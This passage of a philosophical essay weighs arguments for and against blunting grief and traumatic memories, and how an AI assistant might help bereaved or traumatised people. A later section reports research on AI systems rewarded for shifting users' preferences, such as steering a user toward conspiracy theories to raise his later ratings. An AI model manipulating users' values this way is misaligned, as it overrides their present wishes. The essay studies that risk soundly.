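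Moller supports the first step by citing people with disorders of emotion, who do badly at games of chance because bad outcomes no longer seem bad to them, and psychopaths, who reason normally but seem unable to grasp that their victims matter. But these people have a general deficit, whereas the widow six months on has felt her loss acutely and remembers doing so. The argument that she has become blind to her loss therefore depends mostly on a further premise, that insight fades along with the feeling. This seems only partly true, because someone who has once been very hungry understands hunger better for the rest of her life, even if less vividly when she is full.

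For readers who don't care about insight, Moller imagines the Super-resilient, who would walk through fire for their spouses but, when a spouse drops dead in front of them, shrug and see what is on television. Most of us find this disturbing, which suggests that we think some grief is worth having. He also imagines the Sub-resilient, who feel a death as keenly after fifty years as after half an hour. Moller denies that human beings are at a healthy midpoint between the two. Courage avoids what is wrong with both of its extremes, but we still share some of what troubles us in the Super-resilient. He claims only that this gives us reasons for regret, and the benefits of recovery may outweigh them.

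If recovery makes us blind, Menand's pill would only make the widow blind six months sooner. The argument also implies that a widow who is cheerful after two years has some reason to take a pill that would bring her grief back, which hardly anyone would want. People seem to care more about having grieved than about what they could perceive while grieving.

### Grief as attention to a relationship

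Cholbi (2018), in *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief*, agrees with Moller that we can lose insight by the way we grieve, but thinks Moller is wrong about what grief is. Cholbi describes it as a long process of attention to something whose importance the mourner doesn't yet understand, rather than a single perception that is either present or absent. It includes anger, anxiety and sometimes joy as well as sadness. Grief is also partly something the mourner does. A widow can no longer make plans with her husband or be forgiven by him, but she still has some relationship with him. When she decides what to do with his clothes, or how to commemorate him, she is working out what that relationship will now be.

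Cholbi's *Finding the Good in Grief* (2017) explains why this might be good for her. We grieve for people who are central to how we understand ourselves, even if we don't know them. A musician who modelled her work on David Bowie's, for example, could grieve for him. Such a death disturbs what the philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls a practical identity, the values and commitments that explain why a person feels and acts as she does. We usually live by these without examining them.

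The emotions of grief give us evidence about ourselves. A woman who is angry that her dead father missed her graduation learns how much she wanted to share it with him. A doctor who followed her late mother into medicine may realise that she was seeking approval she can no longer get, or that medicine was the right choice anyway. A mourner who pays attention to this evidence can come to know herself better. Cholbi assumes that self-knowledge is good and leaves the defence of that premise for another occasion.

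The most important premise for the pill, though, is that the pain is part of what makes grieving worthwhile. If the pain were only a drawback, like the sting of a vaccination, a painless way to gain the same knowledge would be better. Cholbi compares grief to distance running. When he ran thirty miles or more a week, he began to look forward to the fatigue and found painless runs unsatisfying. The fatigue still hurt, and he would have avoided it in any other setting. He also quotes Augustine, who wrote after a friend's death that he had "no delight but in tears".

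The comparison shows that we can welcome a pain without enjoying it. But a runner chooses the distance and can stop, while the widow cannot stop grieving at four in the morning. Cholbi also tried to relieve any pain that lasted after a run. If the pain of running is good because of the runner's attitude to running, then the pain of grief may not be good for someone with a different attitude to grief, such as the widow, who is asking for her tears to end rather than seeking them out as Augustine did.

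In the 2018 paper, Cholbi goes further and finds "no regular connection" between how much mourners suffer and whether they gain self-knowledge. Someone whose relationship with the dead person was open and mature may need to do little more than miss them. Other people are in great distress but never turn their attention to the relationship, a state he calls quasi-grief. According to the earlier paper, nothing makes up for pain that leads to no self-knowledge.

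The philosopher John Danaher, who wrote about grief on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions after his sister died, says it feels "grubby" to see her death as an opportunity for self-knowledge. The value of his grief should surely have something to do with her. Cholbi answers such complaints by saying that nobody can examine a relationship without also examining the other person in it. That is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. If the widow learned nothing about herself and only came to see more clearly how kind her husband had been, she would still seem to have grieved well.

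### Whether the dead are owed grief

Robert Solomon thought that grief continues love after a death. *Grief and Recovery*, by Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder, reports that he also considered grief in some sense morally obligatory. The idea is that love makes demands on us, some of which remain after the other person dies. Even if we have no duty to feel grief, because nobody can feel sorrow on command, we could have a duty not to suppress it with a pill, since taking a pill is an action.

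This view depends on whether anything could take away grief and leave love. If nothing could, Menand's pill is impossible. But if the pill is possible, the widow who takes it still loves her husband, and it is hard to see what good her sleepless nights would do him.

Many mourners nonetheless feel that recovering means deserting the dead. In Robert Frost's poem "Home Burial", a mother bitterly resents her husband's return to everyday concerns after their child's death. C.S. Lewis felt "a sort of shame" when his grief for his wife first eased. The Preston-Roedders think this worry is about solidarity. We stand by people we love partly by being sad about their misfortunes and keeping them in our thoughts, and someone who is back to normal in two or three months may seem to have stopped doing both.

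They reply that there are other ways to stand by the dead. Karen, whose daughter Claire died in the September 11 attacks, could remember Claire's childhood and their ordinary dinners together, which helped her feel that Claire was still with her. A student whose father had died would choose a quiet time, close her door and look through photographs of him. Such people still think about the death, but they alternate between distressing and comforting thoughts. A survivor can also carry on a project they had begun with the person who died.

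The Preston-Roedders answer another of Moller's arguments in a similar way. Moller holds that if we can manage well without our spouses, they were less important to us than we thought, just as a baseball player is less important if his team does as well without him. The Preston-Roedders reply that people also matter to us by changing who we are. A wife may have given her husband his love of modern dance, and he keeps it however well he copes without her. If he remarries, that shows that someone else can give him company and security, not that he loved his first wife only as a source of these things.

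This is a convincing defence of people who recover quickly by themselves. It only partly applies to the pill, because Karen and the student became calmer while giving the dead a good deal of attention, and a pill could make someone calm without any. The Preston-Roedders also leave aside people who never grieve, and admit they are still uneasy about recovering so fast. Still, the pill wouldn't stop the widow from looking at photographs of her husband, and it might help her if she is too upset to open the album.

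### The Stoic case against grief

In his sixty-third letter, the Roman Stoic Seneca tells Lucilius, who has lost a friend, that it would be better not to grieve at all, though hardly anyone is strong enough for that. He advises, "You have buried one whom you loved; look about for someone to love." He compares a mourner to a man who has lost his only tunic and weeps instead of finding something to cover his shoulders. Cholbi finds the comparison chilling because the people we grieve for are irreplaceable.

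Elsewhere in the letter, Seneca is gentler. He allows tears but not wailing, which he suspects we often do to prove that we feel the loss. He wants the memory of dead friends to become a pleasure, because nobody likes to return to a thought that always hurts.

This advice rests on a theory of value. Stoics call external goods "indifferents", and *Stoic Consolations* explains that they think attachment to such goods exposes us to loss. They think grief involves judging that something very bad has happened and that grieving is the right response. So the Stoics, like Moller, connect grief with how we see value, but they think the mourner sees it wrongly. A strict Stoic would therefore not be satisfied with Menand's pill, because it would remove the widow's pain without correcting her mistake about value.

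Few people now believe that a husband's death is no real loss, and the modern defence of the Stoics doesn't depend on that belief. Danaher argues in *The Badness of Grief* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) that grief is bad on balance and that we should try to limit it. One of his arguments is that death shocks us because we had assumed that ordinary life was stable. The Daoist sage Zhuangzi grieved less for his wife once he saw her death as one more change in nature. Seeing death this way might well soften the shock, but it is less clear why it should soften the loss, since a widow who had always expected to outlive her husband would still miss him.

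Danaher's practical arguments are stronger. Grief can make people withdraw from those who need them. When he heard that his sister was ill, he put off speaking to her for several days because he couldn't face it, and after her death he failed to keep promises to others. Severe grief can also make happy memories too painful to enjoy. Other people's expectations add to the burden, because a mourner who cannot cry may wonder what is wrong with her.

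These are reasons to limit grief, and most of its defenders could accept them. Danaher thinks the two sides largely talk past each other. But they would still disagree about a widow who wanted the pill on the day of the funeral. Cholbi would think she was risking a rare opportunity for self-knowledge. Danaher would be much less sure that she was losing anything she needed, because he doubts that self-knowledge is valuable enough to justify the pain and notes that there are other ways to get it.

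The philosopher Amy Olberding also defends grief for its role in a person's whole life, arguing that people who want deep attachments must be able to grieve. Danaher isn't sure this is true, since happy memories might honour the dead as well as grief does. Even if Olberding is right, the widow could take a pill for one death and still be able to grieve for the next.

### Whether the pain does the teaching

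If the widow takes the pill and a year later knows herself as well as she would have without it, then by Cholbi's argument she has little to regret. It seems possible that she would know herself that well. Cholbi says that grief is not the only source of self-knowledge, and that a divorce can prompt the same questions. With her love and memories intact, she could write about her marriage or talk it over with her sister.

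The pain mainly helps by bringing her back to the loss when she would rather think about something else. Without it, she might intend to write about the marriage and never start, though Cholbi offers no evidence on how often that would happen. The pain is also informative. A man who is surprised by how hard he takes the death of an estranged brother learns something about what the brother meant to him, and he would have missed it if he had taken a pill on the first day. After three weeks, the woman in case A has already learned much of what she could from her pain.

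People probably also stop learning from pain once it becomes severe enough. In The Year of Magical Thinking, Joan Didion describes telling her family that her husband was dead while still believing, on some level, that his death was reversible. She wanted to be alone so that he could come back. Her intense grief went together with a weaker grasp of the facts, which fits poorly with Moller's idea that emotion helps us take in a loss. Lack of sleep seems even less instructive, since a woman who has barely slept for a week is in no condition to rethink her life. So she would lose very little by taking the milder of Menand's two pills, which would let her sleep and eat. She might lose more by taking the stronger one, because longing, anger and guilt are the feelings Cholbi expects her to learn from.

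Even then, self-knowledge is a good that people may choose to go without. Cholbi says that those who don't gain it from grief are not in a bad state, and that their lives are only less good than they could have been. He mentions elsewhere that some women may want to feel the pain of labour as part of giving birth. A decent midwife might tell a woman beforehand what she might miss, but would not refuse her pain relief for that reason if she asked for it. Likewise, the value of grief is a reason to tell the widow what she might be giving up, and perhaps to suggest that she wait, but it is not a strong enough reason to refuse to help her.

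### The widow after three weeks

Nobody can give the woman in case A Menand's pill, but an assistant can help with many of the problems it was supposed to relieve. It can help her sleep, eat and get through the first Sunday alone without threatening anything Moller or Cholbi values. Other ways to reduce her pain would threaten what they value. If an assistant filled every evening with distractions and changed the subject whenever she mentioned her husband, she might feel better, but she could end up in what Cholbi calls quasi-grief, distressed at times but never working out what the marriage meant to her.

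Answering her with a defence of grief would also be a mistake. Moller admits that a philosopher who talks this way to the bereaved is like "a spectator giving cheerful advice at a crucifixion". The Stoics' advice had the same problem. According to Literary Hub's *What Stoic Philosophers Can Teach Us About Grief*, Cicero thought that a sage's lesson should not come at the moment of bereavement, and that it was hard to persuade a mourner that his grief comes from his own judgement. Seneca was more tactful with Marcia, a bereaved mother. Sharpe's *Stoicism and Mourning* quotes him telling her that he is not making light of her misfortune, and granting that sorrow for one's children is natural.

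An assistant could begin in the same way, then ask the widow which part of her grief she most wants to stop. If it is the sleepless nights, the assistant can help without reservation. If she wants to stop missing her husband, the assistant can still help her sleep, and can gently tell her that she may later be glad she kept that part of her grief.

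## The view that the choice belongs to the person

A widow might hear philosophers' arguments for grief, agree with some of them, and still want hers to stop. If the choice belongs to her, an assistant should tell her what she may lose and then help her. In *Therapeutic Forgetting* (2006), the legal scholar Adam Kolber defended this view against the President's Council on Bioethics, arguing that our interest in controlling our own minds entitles us to "a certain freedom of memory".

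He thinks of this freedom as a bundle of rights that nobody has yet defined well. People could weaken or strengthen their memories, and keep them private or reveal them in court. They could also stop others from tampering with their memories, for example if a government tried to make someone forget a secret.

Freedom of memory is mainly a freedom from legal restriction. A man may have the right to tattoo his face, but no particular tattooist has to do it. Similarly, the widow's freedom of memory doesn't oblige a doctor or an assistant to help her. But an aligned assistant is there to serve her, and if the law shouldn't override her judgement about her own memories, the assistant would need more than disapproval to justify overriding it.

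### Kolber's reply to the Council

The Council's first worry was that drugs would spare people the work of coming to terms with what happened. Kolber replies that some experiences offer almost nothing to come to terms with. After a plane crashed in San Diego in 1978, desk clerks and baggage handlers had to collect the bodies, and many were too distraught to return to work. They should never have had this task, so it is hard to see why they should have to grow from it. Other people do eventually gain something from working through a trauma, but a drug might let them do it in two years instead of ten.

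Kolber also doubts that people need trauma to learn how to cope. Many people who cope well have never been in a car crash or suffered a violent crime. This argument is strong for the survivor in case B but weaker for the widow, because almost everyone loses someone they love, and learning to bear that loss may be part of learning to cope. Kolber takes the worry more seriously when someone blunts memories often and for minor reasons.

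On identity, he borrows David Wasserman's idea that bad luck and brain chemistry edit our life stories whether we like it or not, so a person who edits her own may have more say in who she is. Neil Levy, an Oxford researcher quoted in Live Science's *Memory-Erasing Drug Worries Are Overblown, Some Ethicists Say*, adds that our sense of self doesn't depend on every memory. That is true of most memories, though the driver's memory of killing a man may be an exception.

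The Council also feared that life after memory blunting would be less genuine. Kolber complains that the Council never explains what "genuine" means. People tend to overestimate their own abilities and prospects. If a pill cured this, its users would see themselves more accurately but lose a typically human way of seeing themselves, and it is unclear whether their lives would be more or less genuine. A defender of truthful memory can say that accuracy is what matters and welcome the pill, but she would then also have to welcome blunting whenever it makes a memory more accurate.

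Kolber accepts that we sometimes have duties to remember, and that the law may protect memories that serve as evidence. He is less persuaded that we must keep painful memories as a tribute, since a memory means little as a tribute if someone keeps it only because she cannot get rid of it. If the widow could blunt her memories of her husband's last days and chose not to, keeping them would mean more.

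The last worry was that blunting would harden people to the suffering of others. Kolber points out that much of what makes trauma terrible is its effect on survivors, so trauma that hurts them less really is less terrible. Surgeons treat wounded soldiers even though this may make war look less horrible. Few people would have withheld antidepressants from Vincent van Gogh for the sake of his paintings.

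Kolber suspects that several of these worries come from a preference for what is natural. He imagines a world called Dearth, whose inhabitants are like us except that traumatic memories trouble them less. Scientists there invent a drug that would make their memories as painful as ours. Nobody should force a Dearthling to take it. But a human forbidden to use a memory-blunting drug ends up with the same painful memories, except that her suffering comes from not taking a pill rather than from taking one. Some humans are already much like Dearthlings, and may have siblings who are not, so we can't determine how much anyone ought to suffer by appealing to human nature.

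The comparison is more convincing as an argument against a ban than as advice, because a Dearthling might have some reason to take the drug. Moller's Super-resilient, who shrug off a spouse's death, are Dearthlings with respect to grief, and most of us think they are missing something.

### What the person has to weigh

Kolber treats the Council's worries as advice that people may accept or reject. Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, give people a fuller list of considerations: truthfulness, appropriate moral reactions, self-knowledge, agency and moral obligations. They conclude that individuals may decide for themselves as long as they don't harm others, don't harm themselves "in certain ways", and have no prima facie duty to keep the memory (a duty that holds unless something outweighs it).

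In *Should We Be Erasing Memories?*, Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu give two examples of what could go wrong when people forget or soften memories. A soldier who forgets what he did in a war may be wrong about how brave or cruel he is, which could matter in a crisis. A woman injured by a drunk driver takes a drug in hospital that softens the memory. When the driver later asks her to forgive him, she may do so too easily because she has little resentment to overcome. They are less worried that someone could forget a personal tragedy altogether, since family and friends would still know about it.

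How much this position permits depends on which harms to oneself can override a person's choice. In the Big Think interview *Erase Memories to Achieve Your Own "Eternal Sunshine"*, Liao says that wiping all of one's memories would usually be an obvious harm to oneself, and that living in falsehood is a subtler one. If subtle harms were enough to remove a person's right to choose, the Council could accept the principle and still object to most erasures. But Liao also says that people should be allowed to use the drugs as long as they don't harm others. The subtler harms are therefore best understood as harms for the person to weigh, so somebody should tell her about them.

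Some patients wake up during major surgery, and some of them develop PTSD. Kolber (2014) discusses these patients in *The limited right to alter memory*. He thinks anyone who wakes up during major surgery should ordinarily have the chance to erase the memory, because doing so has few drawbacks. The patient hasn't built any of her life around the memory, and nobody else needs her to keep it unless she sues the hospital. The survivor's case was probably similar on the morning after the assault, but she has since lived with the memory for two years.

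### What a valid choice needs

Respecting a choice makes sense only if the choice is the person's own. They have to know what they are choosing, be able to understand and weigh it, be free from pressure, and want it for longer than one bad night. Grief and trauma can interfere with each of these conditions, though less often than people might expect.

The widow needs to know what the edit would do and how she would feel without it, but people are often wrong about how they will feel. In a 1998 study by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, young academics predicted how happy they would be in the years after a tenure decision. They expected a refusal to hurt for much longer than it seemed to have hurt people who had already been refused. Later researchers disputed how large such errors are, and losing a husband is much worse than losing a job. But many widowed people recover within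 months, so a widow who is sure after three weeks that she will always feel this way is probably mistaken, and an assistant can tell her so. The survivor has two years of evidence about her own recovery, although she may not know how well treatment could work.

Tan and Lim (2020), in *A practical approach to the ethical use of memory modulating technologies*, ask whether someone with PTSD can consent to losing the memory that caused it. They quote Hong Kong's mental health law, under which a person lacks capacity if she cannot understand the general nature and effect of a treatment. Most people with PTSD would pass this test, as would most mourners. We don't think that agony invalidates a patient's consent to surgery. Tan and Lim ask that the patient know the possible consequences, but not that she fully understand what living with them would be like. That seems right, since nobody could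 meet the stricter standard.

But Tan and Lim add a second condition, that losing the memory must also bring the patient closer to Aristotle's mean, where she feels neither too much nor too little for her situation. Kolber could hardly accept this as a condition on the patient's right to choose, because someone else might then overrule a competent patient who wanted to feel less than she ought to.

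In some states of grief, people lose the capacity to make decisions. A widow who half believes, as Didion did, that her husband could come back might make decisions about his clothes that she would not make a month later.

Pressure can come from the survivor's family, or from an employer who wants her back at work. Zawadzki warns that people who edit their memories without considering their social lives may become less able to build and maintain an identity autonomously. The survivor's friends, for instance, might still treat her as a victim after she has stopped feeling the pain. Assistants can also exert pressure. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect assistants to influence who people want to become, and think relationships with them should preserve autonomy. If an assistant suggested an edit each time the widow cried, her eventual agreement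 would do little to show that the choice was hers.

Pain, by contrast, makes the edit more attractive by giving her a reason to choose it, as a toothache gives someone a reason to see a dentist.

A wish should also last for some time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines how people's moral decisions shift between sessions. Some participants came to rely on fewer considerations, either because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. An AI system should follow the change if they had worked out what mattered, but perhaps not if they were tired. The widow's request at four in the morning may also reflect either tiredness or what matters to her, and the easiest way to find out is to ask her again after she has slept. The survivor's wish has probably lasted long enough already.

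### Who would take the drug

Newman, Berkowitz and colleagues (2011), in *Attitudes about memory dampening drugs depend on context and country*, asked Americans and New Zealanders to imagine being assaulted, either as a soldier on a peacekeeping mission or as a restaurant manager walking home from work. Participants then said whether they should receive a memory-blunting drug and whether they would want to take it. On the whole they disliked the idea, though Americans who imagined being soldiers favoured access to the drug more than those who imagined being civilians. Newman and Loftus (2012), in *Updating Ebbinghaus on the Science of Memory*, summarise the results as showing that people wanted the choice but most would not take the drug themselves.

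This combination fits Kolber's position well, because people can value a freedom that they don't expect to use. It is much weaker evidence about whether refusing the drug is wise. The participants were imagining an assault, and someone who has never had two years of nightmares may underestimate how much she would want to be rid of them.

Elizabeth Loftus, one of the researchers, drew a different lesson in Live Science. She asked whether we might ever want to force people to take a drug that could protect them, as we do with vaccines, if most would refuse it. Freedom of memory also rules this out, because it protects survivors who would rather keep their terror as well as those who want the drug.

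A speaker on the debate programme Open to Debate defended the same freedom from personal experience, having overridden memories that caused more suffering than anyone had a right to impose. The speaker argued that each of us is in the best position to decide how to endure our own suffering. That is plausible before an edit, but the edit may change the person who decides.

### When the edit changes the judge

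Suppose a future treatment could remove the widow's longing for her husband. An assistant asks her to rate two lives out of 10. She gives 6 to the life in which she goes on grieving, because the grief hurts but feels like part of her marriage, and 4 to the life after treatment. If she had the treatment, she would give the grieving life 2 and the treated life 8, because the grief would then seem to her like pointless misery.

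| Who decides | Grieving life | Edited life | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self | 6 | 4 | No edit |
| The later self | 2 | 8 | Edit |
| Both must agree | 6 and 2 | 4 and 8 | No edit |
| Both, with equal weight | 4 on average | 6 on average | Edit |

Letting the earlier self decide fits the usual idea of consent. Tan and Lim defend it with the example of a chess player who makes a move and then sees that it loses the game. He regrets the move, but it was still his, and he has to play on. They argue that a patient who made an informed choice to erase a memory must likewise live with it, even if she regrets it once her PTSD is gone.

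The comparison leaves out that the edit, unusually, changes the standard by which the widow judges her choice. The chess player learns something new but still wants to win, so his earlier and later selves judge the move by the same standard. The widow might know exactly the same facts about her marriage before and after the edit and still disagree with her earlier self about which life is better.

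The earlier self can also be wrong. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot trained on what a user called Charlie wants when he starts. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy thoughts at that point, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even though he would otherwise have come to question them. A survivor who blames herself when she starts using such a chatbot would face the same danger.

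Letting the later self decide has a worse problem, since it would allow almost any change that leaves the person pleased with it. An edit that made the widow glad that her husband died would be acceptable if it also made her glad of the edit. Her satisfaction afterwards is some evidence that she is no longer in pain, but it is poor evidence that the edit was right, because the edit caused that satisfaction.

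Combining the two sets of ratings seems fairer. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites, argues that a rational choice should combine the weighted values of one's past, present and expected future selves. If the widow's present values have weight *w* and her future values have weight 1 − *w*, the edit scores higher when 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) is greater than 6*w* + 2(1 − *w*). This holds whenever *w* is below 0.75, so the edit goes ahead unless her present values count at least three times as much as her future ones.

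But the numbers don't determine what the weights should be. The ratings may not be on the same scale, since the edit could just have made her rate more generously. And the later self who gives the edited life 8 will exist only if the edit happens, so the assistant disappoints nobody by declining.

### Only changes that both selves endorse

The remaining rule allows an edit only if both selves prefer it. Carroll and colleagues developed a general version of this rule for AI systems that can influence their users' preferences. They call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing, according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among these policies, the system picks one that cannot be made better according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another.

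The widow's edit fails because her present self rates it 2 points below doing nothing, even though her later self would gain 6. The test protects her from an assistant that can make her like what it has done to her, but it also often prevents the assistant from doing anything. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many settings inaction may be the only policy that passes.

Most people who ask for an edit will have different ratings, because they already want it. Suppose the survivor rates her present life 3 and life without the terror 7, and would rate them 2 and 8 afterwards. Her present and later selves both prefer the edit, so it may go ahead. If she would rate them 6 and 4 afterwards, perhaps because she had lost a reason for her work with other survivors, the rule forbids it. The assistant has to predict her later ratings before the edit, and she can't be sure of them either.

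The rule also favours the status quo. Suppose the widow had the edit last year and could now have her longing restored. She rates the edited life 8 and the grieving life 2, so the rule would leave her as she is. It prevents the edit if she hasn't had it and its reversal if she has, even though the two lives are the same either way. Kolber meant his example of Dearth to expose this kind of bias. Perhaps we can defend the bias here because altering someone's mind needs more justification than leaving it alone, but the survivor would then keep having the nightmares.

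### Assistants that gain from changing their users

Months of conversation with an assistant can cause the same problem as a brain treatment by changing what a person values, and the way developers train the assistant may reward it for doing so. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, to whom an AI system can show conspiracy theories. At first he hates them and would rate seeing them at −100, but once they have turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates them at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will choose to convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, because the later ratings outweigh the first.

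The widow's ratings work the same way if they apply to each month and she still judges by her old standards during the month of the edit. With the edit, she rates the first month 4 and every later month 8, compared with 6 every month without it. Both totals are 12 after two months, and after three the edit is ahead by 20 to 18. A system that aimed for the highest total would edit her against her present wishes.

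Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained on engagement come close to this. They compare the standard way of training chatbots, in which people judge replies after reading them, to letting the later self decide. Such training can reward a chatbot for talking people into approving of it. They examined eight possible aims for an AI system, and each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be much use. They are still fairly hopeful, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theoretical solution to the problem.

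Later work has tried different ways to limit the damage. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* proposes that assistants update quickly, because in its simulations people did worse the more strongly their assistants stuck to their past preferences. This makes sense when people change for their own reasons. But after an edit, an assistant that updates quickly would adopt the widow's new ratings at once and find no reason to regret the edit.

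*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes instead to limit how much a system may shift someone's preferences, both at each step and over the whole period. The total limit is essential because, with only a limit of one point a month, the widow would rate both lives 5 after one month and prefer the edited life after two. She would object only to the first step, and after four months she would still reach 2 and 8. A strict total limit would prevent that, but it might also stop a good treatment halfway, because recovering from two years of trauma can greatly change what a person wants.

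### Commitments, delays and reversible steps

People have long guarded against changing their minds by binding themselves beforehand. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begged to go to the Sirens. In a modern version from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later orders some. The widow could similarly ask her assistant never to delete her husband's messages at night, however much she insists.

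An earlier commitment is persuasive when the person made it calmly, understood what she was giving up, and predicted the moment at which she now wants to break it. It is less persuasive when she could not have known what that moment would be like. For example, a woman might promise herself before her husband's death that she would never take anything for grief. She would not yet know how grief feels, and it seems cruel to hold her to the promise.

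A waiting period requires less foresight. The widow would endure some pain while she waits, but her grief is likely to ease in that time, and if it doesn't, she will know more about what she is choosing. The murder witness would lose much more by waiting. He has only hours in which to take the drug, so a rule that made him wait a month would amount to a refusal.

Reversible steps avoid some of this difficulty. An assistant can hide photographs for a month instead of deleting them, and keep a copy of anything it removes. Changes to memory are harder to undo. Tan and Lim point out that stopping a treatment doesn't bring back a memory it has erased. Even when a change can be undone, the changed person may not want to undo it. The widow could write down why she valued her grief and ask the assistant to show her the note in six months. She could then consider her own earlier reasons, even if she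 no longer agreed with them.

These safeguards may be paternalistic. Kolber distinguishes soft paternalism, which serves a person's own considered values, from hard paternalism, which imposes values the person rejects. If a widow asks at four in the morning to have her dead husband's messages deleted, a one-night delay is soft paternalism, because most people in her position would be grateful for it. The delay becomes hard paternalism if it restarts each time she repeats the request, since nothing she says can end it.

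If the person hasn't changed her mind when the wait is over, the assistant knows what she really wants and should help her unless someone else would be harmed. An assistant that looks for another reason to wait was never leaving the choice to her. This matters most for the survivor, who has already waited two years and would keep having nightmares during any further delay.

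## Guilt, testimony and what is owed to other people

Other people sometimes need us to remember things we would rather forget. Kolber (2006) repeats a story about how medieval people kept records before they used writing. When a town received land or two powerful families made an agreement, the adults chose a child of about seven, told the child to watch carefully, and then threw the child into a river. They believed the fright would make the child remember the event for life, and the child had to live with that memory so that the town would have a record.

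The survivor in case B is in a similar position. If she erased her memory of the assault, her attacker might go free and hurt someone else. The driver in case C is also a witness, but he caused the harm he remembers.

### The duty to remember

The President's Council on Bioethics argues that a person's memory belongs partly to society, and uses Holocaust survivors as its example. Dulling an unbearable memory might be good for each survivor, but if most of them did it, everyone else could lose sight of what happened. The Council therefore thinks communities have an obligation to remember such events. It admits that this obligation falls disproportionately, perhaps unfairly, on the people who suffered most, and that "we cannot and should not force" them to endure their memories for the benefit of others.

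This concession makes sense if the duty belongs to the community. A town may have a duty to maintain its war memorial without any particular widow having to polish it. When thousands of people have already testified about an atrocity, very little knowledge of it is lost if one survivor blunts her memories. But every survivor could reason the same way, so a community that wants to remember should record testimony early and look after those who give it. The only living witness to a massacre has a stronger reason to remember than one witness among many, because nobody else can testify to it.

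How much other people would lose if a survivor blunted her memory also depends on what they need from her. If they need the facts, they may lose little. The Council thinks the anguish matters too, and listeners can learn something from a survivor's shaking voice that they can't learn from a list of dates. But a film of her testimony would preserve her voice without requiring her to go on having nightmares.

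The Council would rather that other people helped survivors live with their memories. It suspects that drugs are a false solidarity, because they excuse the rest of us from suffering with survivors. But friends can still support a survivor who takes a drug, and it would be strange to withhold one that helps her sleep so that other people could show more compassion.

### When a memory is evidence

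Kolber points out that courts use memories to find out what happened and can also award damages for the distress that painful memories cause.

Suppose a witness to a gruesome crime takes a drug that weakens her memory of the facts as well as the feeling. She suffers less, but the police lose information. Everyone benefits when a dangerous person goes to prison, while most of the suffering that comes from remembering falls on the witness. If witnesses consider only their own interests, they may forget more than is good for society. Some will still want to remember, because they want to see the attacker punished.

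The law already balances such interests. American courts decide case by case whether surgeons may remove a bullet from a suspect's body for use as evidence. They can order a witness to testify, but in most places someone who sees a crime does not have to report it.

In Kolber's view, blunting a memory could sometimes count as destroying evidence. If a party to a lawsuit does this, the judge or jury may usually presume that the lost evidence would have hurt her case. She might also be guilty of obstructing justice if she knew, or perhaps should have known, that the court would need her memory in an upcoming trial. If she took a memory-blunting drug as a treatment, she might have a defence of medical necessity. Courts generally let people with hazy memories testify, so only thorough erasure would be likely to disqualify her. The other side could still call an expert to cast doubt on her testimony.

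A court could record the survivor's testimony before treatment. This would be feasible for her, since her assault happened two years ago, but hardly for someone who has to take a drug within six hours. About a third of rape victims develop PTSD, according to Farahany's *The Costs of Changing Our Minds*, so most who took the drug that soon would risk weakening their evidence to prevent a disorder they would never have had. Even with a recording, the court must decide whether to admit it, and the defendant's lawyer may later have new questions for the witness. *Another Look at the Legal and Ethical Consequences of Pharmacological Memory Dampening* (2013) adds that in sexual assault cases, other evidence is less likely to make up for a weakened memory.

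An assistant should therefore ask the survivor whether a case is open or she may want to bring one, and suggest that she speak to a lawyer before any treatment that could affect what she remembers. It should not tell her to live with her nightmares until the trial. Henry and colleagues think Kolber makes a strong case for letting people put their mental health ahead of being better witnesses. That seems right for victims, who did nothing to bring this burden on themselves, but less persuasive for the person who caused the harm.

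Memory-blunting drugs could also complicate claims for damages. Suppose the cyclist's wife saw the collision and sues the driver for her distress. A court would value it at $100,000, but it would have been $40,000 if she had taken such a drug. Injured people usually cannot recover losses that they could reasonably have avoided, so the driver might argue that he owes her only $40,000. Kolber reports that courts have generally not required people to reduce their emotional harm, but he thinks this could change if the drugs became popular and worked well. The wife would then receive $60,000 less because she chose to keep her memories as they were. But taking the drug might also reduce the damages she could claim, which could give her a financial reason to go on suffering.

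### Numbing a conscience

The Council also argues that if people who have done wrong could numb their memories, they would never have to face "the harsh judgment of our own conscience" and might take less responsibility for what they do. In the worst case, a criminal would take the drug after one crime and before the next. An attacker could also give it to his victim so that she would feel less wronged.

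Kolber imagines two offenders who take a memory drug, one because he cannot bear his shame and the other so that he can deny the crime more convincingly to the police and a jury. It is already reasonable to be suspicious of offenders who claim amnesia, since by one estimate Kolber cites, 25% to 45% of people convicted of homicide say they cannot remember the killing.

Forgetting his crime makes neither man less responsible for it, but each may be less likely to admit it, make amends or avoid doing it again. The Council treats this as a risk but offers no evidence of how often it would happen. Guilt can also make people behave worse, as when someone is so ashamed that he lies about what he did.

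Soldiers are a harder case because they may have to kill as part of their job. The Council worries that armies could give them drugs between killings, or make numbness part of the job. The Online Ethics Center quotes the philosopher Elisa Hurley's objection that propranolol separates traumatic memories from the emotions that normally come with them. It links her objection to the view that people may need emotional memories to learn morally and exercise moral judgement.

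A soldier at a checkpoint might fire on a car that fails to stop, then find a family inside. His horror may make him wait longer before he fires again. An investigation could also teach him to wait, but he might not follow that rule as carefully. If he had taken propranolol before going on duty, he would not have known whether he would suffer or do something terrible that day. A drug taken in advance cannot spare him undeserved terror while leaving deserved guilt intact.

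No current drug is known to remove a person's conscience. A commentary from the Rotman Institute of Philosophy responds to the fear of "conscienceless soldiers" by saying there is no evidence that propranolol produces them. *Pharmacological Prophylaxes against Moral Injury* nonetheless considers "numbing agents", including propranolol, as a way to protect soldiers from moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something that violates one's conscience. If such a drug worked, an army would have an obvious interest in using it, and a soldier might find it hard to refuse.

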